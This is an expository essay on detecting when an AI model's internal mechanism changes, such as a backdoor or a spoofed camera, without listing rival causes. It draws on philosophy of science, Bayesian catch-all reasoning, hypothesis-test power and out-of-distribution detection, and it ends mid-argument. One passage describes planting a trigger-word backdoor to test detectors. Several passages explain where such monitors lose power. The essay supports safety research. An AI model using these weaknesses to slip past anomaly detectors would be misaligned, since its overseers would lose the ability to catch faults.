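# Detecting changed internal mechanisms without enumerating the alternative hypotheses

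## Why the list of possible causes is never known to be complete

An AI model can keep giving good answers while the internal cause of those answers changes. A developer can list the causes that might replace the original one and test for each. Several kinds of method are meant to work without such a list: statistical tests with no stated alternative; out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike the model's training data; mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags outputs that a model produces for unusual reasons; and open-ended audits, in which investigators do not know what fault, if any, the model has. The case for these methods rests on an old problem in the philosophy of science. Evidence can rule out the explanations people have thought of, but it is much harder to show that they have thought of them all.

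A standard example in AI safety concerns a diamond in a vault. Cameras watch the diamond. An AI model receives the door records, the guards' logs and the camera settings, and predicts whether tomorrow's footage will show the stone. On an ordinary day it predicts that it will, and it is right, because the diamond is there and nobody has moved it. One night a thief takes the diamond and fixes a photograph of it in front of the lens. The model has the records of that night too, and it again predicts footage of a diamond. It is right again. (The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has used this case to define what an anomaly is.)

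A mechanism is the internal computation by which a model produces a given output on a given input. On an ordinary day, the model predicts that the cameras will show the diamond because nobody has opened the vault and the diamond is still on its pedestal. On the night of the theft, it makes the same prediction because of the photograph. A behavioural test only compares the output with the right answer, and the output is right in both cases. If two mechanisms lead to the same output on every test input, passing a thousand tests is no evidence for one over the other. An input on which their outputs differ would distinguish them, but to choose that input the tester needs some idea of what the rival mechanism is.

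### Elimination and the closed list

The owner of the vault can weigh the pedestal to rule out the photograph, since that trick leaves the pedestal empty, but a glass copy of the right weight would still pass. Inspecting the object under a jeweller's lamp would rule out glass, but not other tricks that nobody thought to check for.

Eliminative inference is the philosophers' term for listing the possible explanations, refuting all but one, and accepting the one that remains. It works when the list is complete. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, gives the example of a murder in a secluded manor with five suspects, where evidence that clears four of them establishes the guilt of the fifth. This conclusion depends on knowing that only those five people could have committed the murder.

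Physicists can rarely be sure they have listed every possible explanation. The physicist Pierre Duhem used light as an example, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. If one of two contradictory theorems in geometry is false, the other must be true. But refuting the theory that light is a swarm of projectiles does not prove that light is a wave, because it might be something else. *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* adds the mathematical analogy that infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and each new point rules out infinitely many of them but leaves infinitely many others. The entry also warns that science is seldom a matter of fitting curves. The analogy shows that a list can stay open however much data comes in, but it gives no reason to take the remaining curves seriously.

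The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford argued from history that scientists have repeatedly overlooked unconceived alternatives, which are serious rival explanations of the evidence that nobody has yet thought of. *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* examines one case. Darwin supposed that every cell of the body throws off tiny particles, called gemmules, which circulate, multiply, gather in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring, where they direct growth. Novick and Scholl recount in *Presume It Not* that this explained why children resemble their parents, how animals regrow limbs and why a trait can reappear after skipping generations. Darwin wrote to a friend in 1868 that he felt sure the idea would come back one day even if it died now.

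Darwin missed a whole class of theories in which parents and children resemble each other because both grow from the same hereditary material, as in modern genetics, and not because the parent's body shapes the child's. Such theories had as much explanatory power as pangenesis, but Darwin failed to see them as serious contenders even when Francis Galton presented one. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, summarises Stanford's other cases: Galton did not consider that the expression of a hereditary unit might depend on its neighbours, and August Weismann did not conceive of a process by which specialised cells could each hold a full copy of the hereditary information.

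Stanford argues from such cases that past scientists typically failed to conceive of serious alternatives to their favoured theories. He concludes that present scientists probably fail too, so nobody should believe a fundamental theory that rests on eliminating the alternatives. Magnus points out that this is an induction over scientists, not theories. Realists, who hold that our best theories are at least approximately true, therefore cannot answer it just by saying that theories have improved, since the people who think them up have the same sort of minds as Darwin.

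The induction is still the weak part of Stanford's argument. Ruhmkorff grants that individual scientists are bad at noticing rival theories, but objects that this does not show that rivals usually exist. The sample is also biased, because Stanford took a series of theories about the same phenomena, and in any such series all but one will look false today. Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith add that the scientific community found the missing alternatives fairly quickly, even if individual scientists overlooked them.

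Rowbottom's *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives* gives a version that survives these objections because it doesn't rely on an inference from past to present. A theory's success against all its known rivals doesn't show that it would also do well against the unknown ones, so anyone who claims that the list is complete must justify that claim. This version is more useful for AI models because there is no long record of discarded theories about any one network's mechanisms from which to generalise.

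### The catch-all hypothesis in Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising the probability of a hypothesis in the light of evidence, shows where the trouble sits. Let *h* be the hypothesis that the diamond is in the vault and *e* the evidence. Let *h*₁ to *h*ₙ be the rivals that somebody has named: a photograph, a glass copy and so on. Let *c* be the catch-all hypothesis, that every explanation so far listed is false. Then

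P(*h* | *e*) = P(*h*) P(*e* | *h*) / [ P(*h*) P(*e* | *h*) + P(*h*₁) P(*e* | *h*₁) + … + P(*h*ₙ) P(*e* | *h*ₙ) + P(*c*) P(*e* | *c*) ]

The denominator is P(*e*), the overall probability of the evidence, summed over all the ways it could have come about. P(*h*) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence came in. P(*e* | *h*) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The theorem holds only if the hypotheses in the denominator exclude one another and together cover every possibility, which is why the last term is needed.

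That term can change the answer a lot. Suppose the owner starts with a probability of 0.5 for the diamond, 0.1 for the photograph and 0.4 for the catch-all. Suppose also that good footage and a correct weight on the pedestal are certain if the diamond is there and impossible if the thief used a photograph. Observing both then eliminates the only named rival, but the probability of the diamond still depends on the catch-all. It rises to about 0.99 if the evidence has a probability of 0.01 under the catch-all, but only to about 0.56 if the evidence is certain under it.

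Ruhmkorff returned to this arithmetic in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*. If the catch-all, which covers every theory nobody has stated, probably contains at least one rival as plausible as the best available theory, then it should be at least about as probable as that theory. Ruling out the named rivals can then never raise the best theory's probability above roughly one half. Only evidence against the catch-all could do that, and it is hard to see what would count as evidence against an unstated theory.

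So the owner needs both a prior and a likelihood for the catch-all, and philosophers have found trouble with both. Abner Shimony introduced and named the catch-all in 1970 as a way for a Bayesian to keep an open mind. According to *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016), he gave numerical priors to the other hypotheses and suggested giving none to this one. In *Vindication*, a reply to a critic, Shimony describes open-mindedness as the condition that a seriously proposed hypothesis should start with enough probability to have a chance of winning. Nobody has proposed the contents of the catch-all, so this condition sets no figure for its prior. Wesley Salmon, another philosopher of science, nevertheless reports that Shimony allowed the catch-all a fairly high prior, because science is difficult and the right answer has often been one that nobody had conceived. Salmon's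 report is consistent with Wenmackers and Romeijn's only if "fairly high" is a rough judgement, not a number.

The catch-all hypothesis combines every hypothesis that nobody has thought of. Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, calls its likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the catch-all is true, "utterly intractable". Some of the hypotheses in it would make the evidence certain and others would make it impossible, so the likelihood depends on which hypotheses it includes and how much weight each has. Salmon writes that working this out would require predicting the future history of science.

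Leaving out the catch-all term is a mistake, as an example from Salmon shows. Physicists in the nineteenth century weighed the wave theory of light against the particle theory. Neither could explain why a gas blocks light of one precise wavelength and lets through light of almost the same wavelength. A physicist who compared only these two theories would still have chosen one of them. Salmon says that, in retrospect, the catch-all was in a very strong position, and the phenomenon turned out to belong with the problems about atoms that helped to overthrow classical physics.

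Salmon's own way out is to stop asking how probable any one theory is and to compare named theories in pairs:

P(*h* | *e*) / P(*h*₁ | *e*) = [ P(*h*) / P(*h*₁) ] × [ P(*e* | *h*) / P(*e* | *h*₁) ]

P(*e*) is the same for both theories, so it cancels, and the catch-all cancels with it. The remaining terms are manageable, but the owner learns only whether the diamond is likelier than the photograph, and both could still be improbable. Rowbottom objects that success relative to known rivals has no obvious connection to truth. The formula also shows why good behaviour cannot separate mechanisms that predict the same behaviour. If both hypotheses make the evidence certain, the second bracket equals one and the test leaves the odds unchanged.

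John Earman examined a proposal for assigning a probability to a newly conceived theory. Under this proposal, called "shaving off", the new theory gets its probability from the catch-all, and the older theories keep theirs. Wenmackers and Romeijn report that Earman was not satisfied with it, because later theories get smaller and smaller shares and because it does not fit scientific revolutions, in which a radically new theory also changes the older theories' probabilities. Shaving off also helps the vault's owner only after someone has thought of the glass copy, and the thief may already have left by then.

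Stanford (2009), in *Scientific Realism, the Atomic Theory, and the Catch-All Hypothesis*, treats the inability to consider every serious alternative as the most significant challenge to realism. He accepts that some lists of alternatives are complete, so he needs a way to tell which ones. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* gives a realist reply, arguing that he has no way to do this. He can't rely on whether a list seems complete, because scientists in his own cases thought they had covered everything. History is a poor guide too, because modern genetics differs so much from Darwin's theory that it is unclear which past failures carry over. If people are bad at judging when a list is complete, they cannot say which particular conclusions are in danger.

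I think the reply works against the claim that rivals probably exist in a given case.

It does not show that serious rivals are absent, and anyone relying on a conclusion needs them to be. Ruhmkorff concedes that elimination ending in full belief requires some justification for thinking that no serious rivals remain, and that realists have not supplied it. Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, looks for that justification in social and historical facts, such as how a scientific community is organised and how long a theory has been around. Such facts may support a theory that many people have spent a century trying to replace, but they do little to support an explanation of a model that finished training last month.

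Novick and Scholl offer a different defence, which gives a reason to look inside the model. Darwin's contemporaries did not in fact accept pangenesis. Critics such as George Henry Lewes granted that it explained the facts but complained that nobody had shown gemmules to exist. On Novick and Scholl's account, biologists want independent evidence that a cause exists and that it can produce the effect, and they then ask whether it is responsible in the particular case. The vault's owner can establish the first two points by going in and handling the diamond. Only the answer to the third changes on the night of the theft, because the diamond still exists and can still produce the image, but a photograph produces it instead.

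### Testing only whether the usual cause is at work

Perhaps the owner only needs to know whether the usual cause produced today's footage, not what the thief did. Testing this doesn't seem to require a list of other possible causes.

In an example from Wenmackers and Romeijn, a food inspector orders five dishes and checks each with a test strip for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen is careful and a 20% chance if it is careless. All five strips come up positive. The chance of that is one in ten billion for a careful kitchen and one in 3,125 for a careless one, so the results favour carelessness by a factor of more than three million. But the inspector begins to suspect that the strips are contaminated. She had grounds for suspicion before she thought of the strips, because her results were very improbable under both of her original hypotheses.

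The vault footage looks just as it would if the diamond were there, so the warning has to come from some other quantity. An anomaly detector learns what values are normal for such quantities and flags departures, without needing examples of abnormal ones. Any such detector has four parts.

The baseline is the trusted data, or the earlier version of the model, that defines what counts as normal. For the vault, it might be 1,000 days on which a guard checked the diamond in person. The features are the quantities the detector measures, such as the weight on the pedestal and the temperature of the room. The detector combines the features into a single number, the anomaly score, which is higher for days that look less like the baseline. The threshold is the score above which the detector raises an alarm. If the owner sets the threshold so that 10 of the 1,000 baseline days exceed it, about one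 normal day in a hundred should set off a false alarm, as long as normal days keep resembling the baseline.

Nothing in this recipe names a thief, though the features settle which thefts can raise the score. A detector that measures only the footage gives the photograph a normal score. Adding the weight of the pedestal exposes the photograph and still misses the glass copy. (Rowbottom extends the argument from unconceived theories to unconceived instruments, which is an uncomfortable thought for anyone choosing features.)

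### Features inside a neural network

For an AI model, the features often come from inside the network. A neural network is a series of arithmetic operations arranged in layers. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and they normally stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the numbers it computes as it processes an input. Activations change from one input to the next, so they contain some information about how the network reached its output. A single layer of a large language model can produce thousands of activations for each fragment of text, too many for a person to check by eye.

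Researchers can use probes and sparse autoencoders to make activations easier to read. A probe is a small classifier trained to recover one piece of information from the activations, such as whether the vault model represents the door as open. Training a probe usually takes labelled examples, so researchers have to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of items by trying to reconstruct the activations from as few active items as possible. Researchers work out afterwards what an item stands for, usually by looking at the inputs that make it active. If an item that was inactive on all 1,000 baseline days becomes active tonight, researchers have a reason to investigate, even if they don't yet know what the item means.

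To test a detector, researchers need cases where they know the mechanism has changed. They can create such cases by planting a backdoor, a mechanism that changes a model's behaviour when a trigger appears in the input. For example, they might train the vault model to predict footage of a diamond whenever a certain odd word appears in the guards' log, whatever the other records show. The researchers know which inputs contain the word, so they can measure whether the detector, which has no such labels, gives those inputs higher scores.

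The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the detector scores a random anomalous case above a random normal one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If three anomalous inputs score 9, 7 and 4, and three normal ones score 5, 3 and 2, the anomalous input scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. AUROC does not depend on the choice of threshold or on how rare anomalies are. If a theft happens on one day in 10,000 and the threshold lets through one false alarm per hundred normal days, the owner will answer about a hundred false alarms for every theft, even if the detector catches every theft.

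## Statistical tests that name no alternative

A significance test is a simple anomaly detector. A statistician states a null hypothesis, which describes how the data should look if nothing unusual is going on. She chooses a test statistic, a single number calculated from the data, and works out how much it would vary if the null hypothesis were true. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If it is below a level she set in advance, often 5%, she rejects the null hypothesis without having to say what is true instead.

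### The food inspector's third hypothesis

Wenmackers and Romeijn describe a food inspector whose five test strips all came up positive. She could reject both of her hypotheses in this way. If the infection rate is 1% in a careful kitchen and 20% in a careless one, the probability of five positives is 0.01⁵ = 0.0000000001 for the careful kitchen and 0.2⁵ = 0.00032 for the careless one. Five positives out of five is the most extreme result possible, so these probabilities are also the p-values, and both are far below 5%.

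Applying Bayes' theorem with equal priors gives a very different impression, because the probability that the kitchen is careless rises to about 0.9999997. The two hypotheses share all the probability, so evidence against one counts in favour of the other, even if both fit badly.

Her third hypothesis is that the strips are contaminated and turn positive whatever is in the dish. It gives five positives a probability of 1, which is 3,125 times their probability under carelessness. Even if she had initially thought contamination a hundred times less likely than carelessness, it would now be about 31 times more likely, and she doesn't need to order any more dishes. Wenmackers and Romeijn remark that a bad fit like this typically prompts a new theory, but they leave the decision to look for one outside their formal model.

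A low likelihood is not enough by itself to cast doubt on a hypothesis. Any particular sequence of 100 tosses has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰ if the coin is fair, so seeing one is no reason to suspect the coin. The inspector's result is suspicious because other results were much more probable. A careless kitchen would produce exactly one positive in five about 41% of the time. The p-value takes this into account, but to calculate it she has to rank the possible results from ordinary to extreme, in this case by the number of positives.

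### Checking a model against its own predictions

Bayesian statisticians can run the same kind of test on all their assumptions at once. Box (1982), in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, argued that science needs two kinds of inference, estimation and criticism. In estimation, statisticians assume a model and use Bayes' theorem to work out what the data imply about its unknown quantities. In criticism, they check whether the data could plausibly have come from the model, which requires something like a significance test.

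Box's test uses the predictive distribution, which gives the probability of each possible set of data *y* before anyone collects it:

p(*y*) = ∫ p(*y* | θ) p(θ) dθ

Here θ is the unknown quantity, p(θ) is its prior, and the integral averages the predictions over all values of θ. In Box's example, θ is the success rate in a series of trials, and the prior puts it at around 0.2. Three successes in ten trials are unremarkable, since results no more probable than this one have a total probability of 0.42. For eight successes, that total is 0.0013, which casts doubt on the model and especially on the prior. Bayes' theorem would still have produced an estimate from the eight successes and the prior, with no indication that the two were incompatible.

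With equal priors, the inspector's predictive probability for five positives is the average of her two likelihoods, about 0.00016. Five is the least probable of the six possible counts, so the check casts doubt on all her assumptions, including that the strips work.

Box also showed what can go wrong without such a check. Suppose an investigator compares three models and gives the third a probability of 0.998. If a fourth model, which nobody considered, is a thousand times more probable than the other three together, the third model's probability should be about 0.001. Box thought that studying the third model's errors would probably have shown that it was inadequate, and might have given clues to the fourth.

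Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, defend a similar procedure. They fit a model, simulate new data sets from it, and compare these with the real data, often by eye. They prefer this to adding a catch-all hypothesis, whose likelihood nobody knows how to calculate. One of their examples is a study of how redrawing electoral districts affects partisan bias in American states. The usual model assumed that redistricting shifts the bias towards one party by a constant amount. The researchers tried a model in which the effect depends on how biased the old map was only after a graph showed that the usual one didn't fit. They found that redistricting mainly reduced bias, whichever party it had favoured.

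Gelman and Shalizi point out that by the start of the twentieth century, physicists knew of enough anomalies, such as the orbit of Mercury, to see that Newtonian physics had serious problems, even though they did not yet have relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it.

A high p-value from a model check shows only that one aspect of the data is unsurprising under the model. Rejection can also mean little, because statistical models are approximations and enough data will reject almost any of them. Gelman and Shalizi therefore focus on how a model fails. They recommend choosing a test statistic that is sensitive to the errors that would undermine the conclusions, which requires some idea of what might be wrong.

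### Whether the choice of statistic already names an alternative

Suppose the inspector tests twenty dishes from a kitchen she believes to be careless, and exactly four strips are positive, as she expects. A test that counts positives finds nothing unusual. But the four positives came one after another. Only 17 of the 4,845 ways to place four positives among twenty dishes put them side by side, so this would happen by chance about once in 285 times. A test for runs would detect it. Both tests have the same null hypothesis, so the null hypothesis gives her no basis for choosing between them.

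This question divided the founders of modern hypothesis testing. Ronald Fisher popularised significance tests in the 1920s without explaining his choice of test statistics, as Lehmann recounts in *The Fisher, Neyman-Pearson Theories of Testing Hypotheses*. In 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson gave a basis for choosing by introducing alternatives to the hypothesis being tested. A test can reject a true hypothesis or fail to reject a false one. They fixed the rate of the first error and looked for the test with the lowest rate of the second, which is the test with the highest power. Power is the probability that a test rejects the hypothesis when a given alternative is true, so nobody can calculate it without naming an alternative.

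Fisher objected that nobody can calculate the rate of type II errors from the null hypothesis alone, because that rate depends on the alternative, which is unknown. He accepted that some tests are more sensitive than others and that the same data can contradict a hypothesis in several ways. But he thought an experienced researcher knows which discrepancy is of interest and doesn't need a theory to choose the test.

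Senn (2012), in *Fisher's alternative to the alternative*, discusses a letter that Fisher wrote to Chester Bliss in 1938. Bliss had analysed transformed data, and another statistician had pointed out that the original values gave a different result. On Senn's reading, Fisher argued that a null hypothesis permits infinitely many test statistics, and that power cannot settle the choice between them because it depends on an alternative that the researcher has no way to choose. Anyone who knew what would be true if the null hypothesis failed would already know more than the experiment was meant to discover. In Senn's account, Fisher instead recommended the statistics that have rejected null hypotheses most often in past valid tests, so the choice of statistic comes before any belief about alternatives.

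Senn is sympathetic but thinks this is not entirely fair to Neyman and Pearson, because few statisticians have enough experience to rely on it alone. The philosopher Deborah Mayo replied to Senn that choosing a measure of distance from the null hypothesis amounts to specifying a general alternative, even if only a direction. Christian Hennig, another commenter, pointed out that it is useful to know which departures from the null a test detects well and which it detects badly, however the statistician arrived at the test.

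Fisher was right that a researcher can run a test without stating an alternative. But the choice of statistic determines the test's power against each possible alternative, whether or not anyone calculates it. His appeal to experience works best for familiar kinds of failure, because a researcher can learn little from a statistic's past rejections about a kind of failure that has never occurred before.

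Box's own way of designing checks supports Mayo's point. Bailey and Box (1980), in *The Duality of Diagnostic Checking and Robustification in Model Building*, start from a flaw that the investigator fears. They represent it by a number β, which has the value β₀ if the model is right, and use the statistic

g(*y*) = ∂ log p(*y* | β) / ∂β, evaluated at β = β₀

The score measures how quickly the data would become more probable if β moved away from β₀. If the investigator suspects that each error depends on the one before, the resulting test uses the correlation between successive errors. Someone inspecting the errors with that suspicion would probably notice four positive ones in a row.

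### The cost of looking in every direction

Measuring everything can make a change in one quantity harder to detect than measuring that quantity alone. As a made-up example, suppose that many independent measurements each normally vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and that something shifts the mean of one of them by 3 without affecting the rest. A statistician who measures only that quantity, and raises an alarm at the 5% level when it is more than 1.96 from zero in either direction, has a power of about 0.85.

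Now suppose she doesn't know which measurement to watch, so she takes 100 of them and uses a chi-square test, which squares the values and adds them up. Without a shift, the sum averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. She sets her threshold at 124.3, which the sum then exceeds only 5% of the time. The shift adds 3² = 9 to the average, less than one standard deviation, so the power falls to 0.16. With 1,000 measurements, the threshold is about 1,075 and the average with the shift is only 1,009, so the power is 0.07, barely above the 5% false alarm rate.

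*Power Enhancement in High Dimensional Cross-Sectional Tests* (2013) gives the same explanation for tests of many quantities at once. When only a few have changed, the errors in the rest add up and hide the change. *Testing Many Restrictions Under Heteroskedasticity* (2020) finds that in such cases the smallest detectable change grows with the fourth root of the number of quantities tested. In the example, restoring a power of 0.85 would require a shift of about 6.7 standard deviations with 100 measurements and about 11 with 1,000.

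The largest measurement, ignoring signs, is a better statistic here. The statistician again sets the threshold to give 5% false alarms overall.

| Measurements taken | Power of the chi-square test | Power of the largest-value test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

But if all 100 measurements shift by one standard deviation, the largest-value test raises an alarm only about half the time, while the chi-square test almost always does.

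Statisticians can combine the two approaches. *Power in High-Dimensional Testing Problems* (2017) describes how adding a component based on the largest value lets a test based on a sum of squares detect concentrated changes that it would otherwise miss. In large samples, the addition does not raise the false alarm rate or reduce power against other changes. In simulations reported in *An omnibus test for the global null hypothesis* (2017), a combined test had nearly 20 percentage points more power than Fisher's method of pooling p-values when only one of many hypotheses was false. Fisher's method was slightly better when many were false. A combined test protects against the worst cases, but it still has to divide its power among the possible changes.

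### Janssen's theorem

Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, proved a limit on how widely any test can spread its power. The theorem concerns tests of whether data follow a given distribution, such as whether numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, when the alternative could be almost anything. There might be too many numbers in the upper half or at both ends, or their density might rise and fall many times across the whole range. Each pattern is a direction in which the data can depart from the null hypothesis, and there are infinitely many directions at right angles to one another. The length of a departure measures how easy it is to detect with a test designed for it, in the same units as the shift of 3 in the example above.

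Janssen showed that for any test with false alarm rate α, any maximum length *K* and any small tolerance ε, there is a finite set of directions such that the test's power is within ε of α against every departure that is at right angles to all of them and no longer than *K*. The test raises an alarm for those departures hardly more often than it would if nothing were wrong. The directions depend on the test, but their number has an upper limit that is the same for every test.

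The proof treats power as a budget. For each of a set of directions at right angles to one another, let *d*ᵢ be the largest difference between the test's power and α for departures of length up to *K*. Then

Σ *d*ᵢ² ≤ α(1 − α)(exp(*K*²) − 1)

With α = 0.05 and *K* = 1, the right-hand side is about 0.08, so at most eight directions can have a power of 0.15 or more. The limit rises very quickly with *K*. At *K* = 3 the right-hand side is about 385, which would allow more than 38,000 such directions. The number of directions is finite, but it need not be small. The chi-square test in the example is far below the limit.

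Janssen's result holds for samples of every size, provided that the departures shrink in proportion to 1/√*n* for *n* observations. It does not cover a departure that stays the same size while data accumulate. Many standard tests are consistent, which means that their power against any fixed alternative approaches 1 as the sample grows. This is compatible with Janssen's result because the length of a fixed departure grows with √*n* and eventually exceeds any *K*. Suppose one of 1,000 quantities has shifted by 0.3 standard deviations, and the chi-square test is applied to the averages of repeated observations. With 100 observations of each quantity, the shift in the average is 3 of its own standard deviations and the power is 0.07, as before. With 1,000 observations the power is about 0.62, and with 10,000 it is practically 1.

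Consistency can still be misleading at realistic sample sizes. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap, over all values, between the proportion of the data below a value and the proportion the null hypothesis predicts. It is consistent against every alternative in this setting, but Janssen reports that it is mainly sensitive to changes in the median. Inglot and Ledwina (1996), in *Asymptotic Optimality of Data-Driven Neyman's Tests for Uniformity*, note that in moderate samples this test and others like it often detect only a few kinds of departure.

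Inglot and Ledwina studied a more flexible test that uses the data to decide how many patterns of departure to measure. They proved that, for any departure in a large class of smooth ones, it is asymptotically as efficient as a test designed for that departure. Janssen's theorem still holds, because their result concerns departures that shrink more slowly than 1/√*n* and a false alarm rate that falls towards zero. If the departures shrink as fast as Janssen assumes, the flexible test almost always measures only the first pattern on its list. Janssen points out that its power against departures at right angles to that pattern is then no higher than its false alarm rate.

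## Detecting unusual inputs

Machine learning researchers run the same kind of test on single inputs. The null hypothesis is that a new input comes from the same distribution as the model's training data, and researchers don't have to specify where else it might have come from.

An out-of-distribution detector is an anomaly detector whose baseline is the model's training data. It scores each new input and flags those beyond a threshold, which researchers typically set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. As Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, point out, setting the threshold requires no unfamiliar data. Evaluating the detector does, so researchers use a second dataset to play the part of the unknown. Besides AUROC, they usually report what will be called the miss rate here: the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when 95% of familiar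 ones do. (Most papers call it FPR95.)

### Confidence, distance and likelihood

A classifier computes a number called a logit for each class it can choose. The softmax function turns the logits *f*₁ to *f*ₖ into probabilities, and the simplest score is the largest of these, the classifier's confidence:

confidence(*x*) = max over *c* of exp(*f*_c(*x*)) / Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ(*x*))

The detector flags inputs with low confidence. But softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 10, 0 and 0 give a confidence of 0.9999, and so do logits of 5, −5 and −5. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall level:

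*E*(*x*) = −log Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ(*x*))

The energy is about −10 for the first set of logits and −5 for the second, and a higher energy marks an input as more unusual. Liu and colleagues give an example from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The classifier's confidence was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Across six datasets of images from outside CIFAR-10, replacing confidence with energy cut the average miss rate from 51% to 33%.

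A second family of scores measures distance from the training data. The layer just before the logits represents each input as a list of features φ(*x*). Sun and colleagues scale this list to length 1, giving *z* = φ(*x*)/‖φ(*x*)‖, and measure how far the new input is from its *k*-th nearest neighbour among the training examples:

*r*ₖ(*x*) = ‖*z* − *z*₍ₖ₎‖

On a CIFAR-10 classifier, this score with *k* = 50 had an average miss rate of 29% across five other datasets, compared with 38% for the energy score and 58% for the confidence score.

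The third family uses a generative model that learns a probability density *p*(*x*) over the inputs. The detector scores each input by −log *p*(*x*) and flags those with low likelihood. This looks like the most principled of the three families because it seems to measure directly how unusual an input is.

### Foreign images with a higher likelihood

It failed badly in practice. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and then gave it images from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They report likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ *p*(*x*) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

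| Glow's training data | New images from the same dataset | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN, house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothes) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 values, so the difference in likelihood averaged about 3,300 bits per image in favor of the house numbers. Histograms showed that the whole set had shifted, so a few outliers did not cause the difference. Glow models trained on celebrity faces or on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, also gave house numbers a higher likelihood than images from their own datasets. Two other kinds of generative model also gave the unfamiliar images a higher likelihood. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood.

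Glow converts an image *x* into an equally long list of values *f*(*x*), which should look like draws from a normal distribution. Its log-likelihood has two terms:

log *p*(*x*) = log *p*_z(*f*(*x*)) + log |det ∂*f*/∂*x*|

The second term measures how much *f* stretches the space around the image. Nalisnick and colleagues found that this term gave the house numbers their higher density. They then trained a version of the model in which the term is the same for every image, but the house numbers still had higher density. For that version, they could explain the gap by the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's density.

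Others have offered different explanations. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the effect is strongest when the foreign data are simpler than the training data. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, attribute the effect to the single normal distribution that such models usually start from, which may not suit data that fall into several clusters. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, also ask why the models never generate the foreign images to which they give such high likelihoods. They answer that a region can have a very high density and still contain almost no probability if it is small enough.

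For example, suppose an image consisted of 3,072 independent values, each normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The all-zero image has the highest density, about 10⁶⁶⁷ times that of a typical sample. But the squares of the values in a sample add up to about 3,072, with a standard deviation of only 78, so a sample near zero practically never occurs. A detector that flags low likelihoods would therefore rate the all-zero image as the most normal and fail to flag it.

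One remedy is to flag inputs whose likelihood is too high as well as those whose likelihood is too low. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several others, including corrections for image complexity, and objects that they all reduce the model to one or a few numbers. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, restores the expected order of likelihoods by adding stronger disturbances to inputs that look less like stored training examples. The cause of the failure is still unsettled. *Resultant* (2024) points out, for instance, that complexity cannot explain it when both datasets are about equally complex.

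Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a better generative model would not solve the problem. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an input is unfamiliar are proportional to

*p*(*x* | unfamiliar) / *p*(*x* | familiar)

A generative model supplies only the denominator. The numerator is the likelihood of the catch-all hypothesis, and a detector that ranks inputs by −log *p*(*x*) in effect treats it as constant. (The ranking then also depends on the coordinates that describe the input.)

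In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar and unfamiliar inputs are normally distributed with means of 0 and 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the familiar data flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, whose mean is far below zero, flags only high values and reaches 0.92. But if the unfamiliar inputs had a mean of −2 instead, the wrong model's AUROC would be 0.08. The wrong model does better only when its mean is off in the direction away from the unfamiliar inputs. A similar effect may explain why, in *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025), partly trained generative models mostly detect foreign images better than fully trained ones.

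### What is learnable without examples of the unfamiliar

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when any detection method could work. They considered pairs of distributions, one familiar and one unfamiliar. An algorithm sees samples only from the familiar distribution and must produce a rule for telling the two apart. Detection is learnable over a collection of pairs if, as the sample grows, the same algorithm's expected error on every pair approaches the lowest that any available rule could achieve on that pair.

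If the collection includes every possible pair, detection is not learnable. The obstacle is overlap. Let α be the share of unfamiliar inputs in use. A rule that flags a fraction *a* of familiar inputs and passes a fraction *b* of unfamiliar ones has the error

(1 − α)*a* + α*b*

In the extreme case, the two distributions are identical, so *a* + *b* = 1 for every rule. The best rule flags nothing when α is below one half and everything when α is above it. The algorithm cannot determine α from familiar samples, so it must produce the same rule in both cases, and no rule is best in both.

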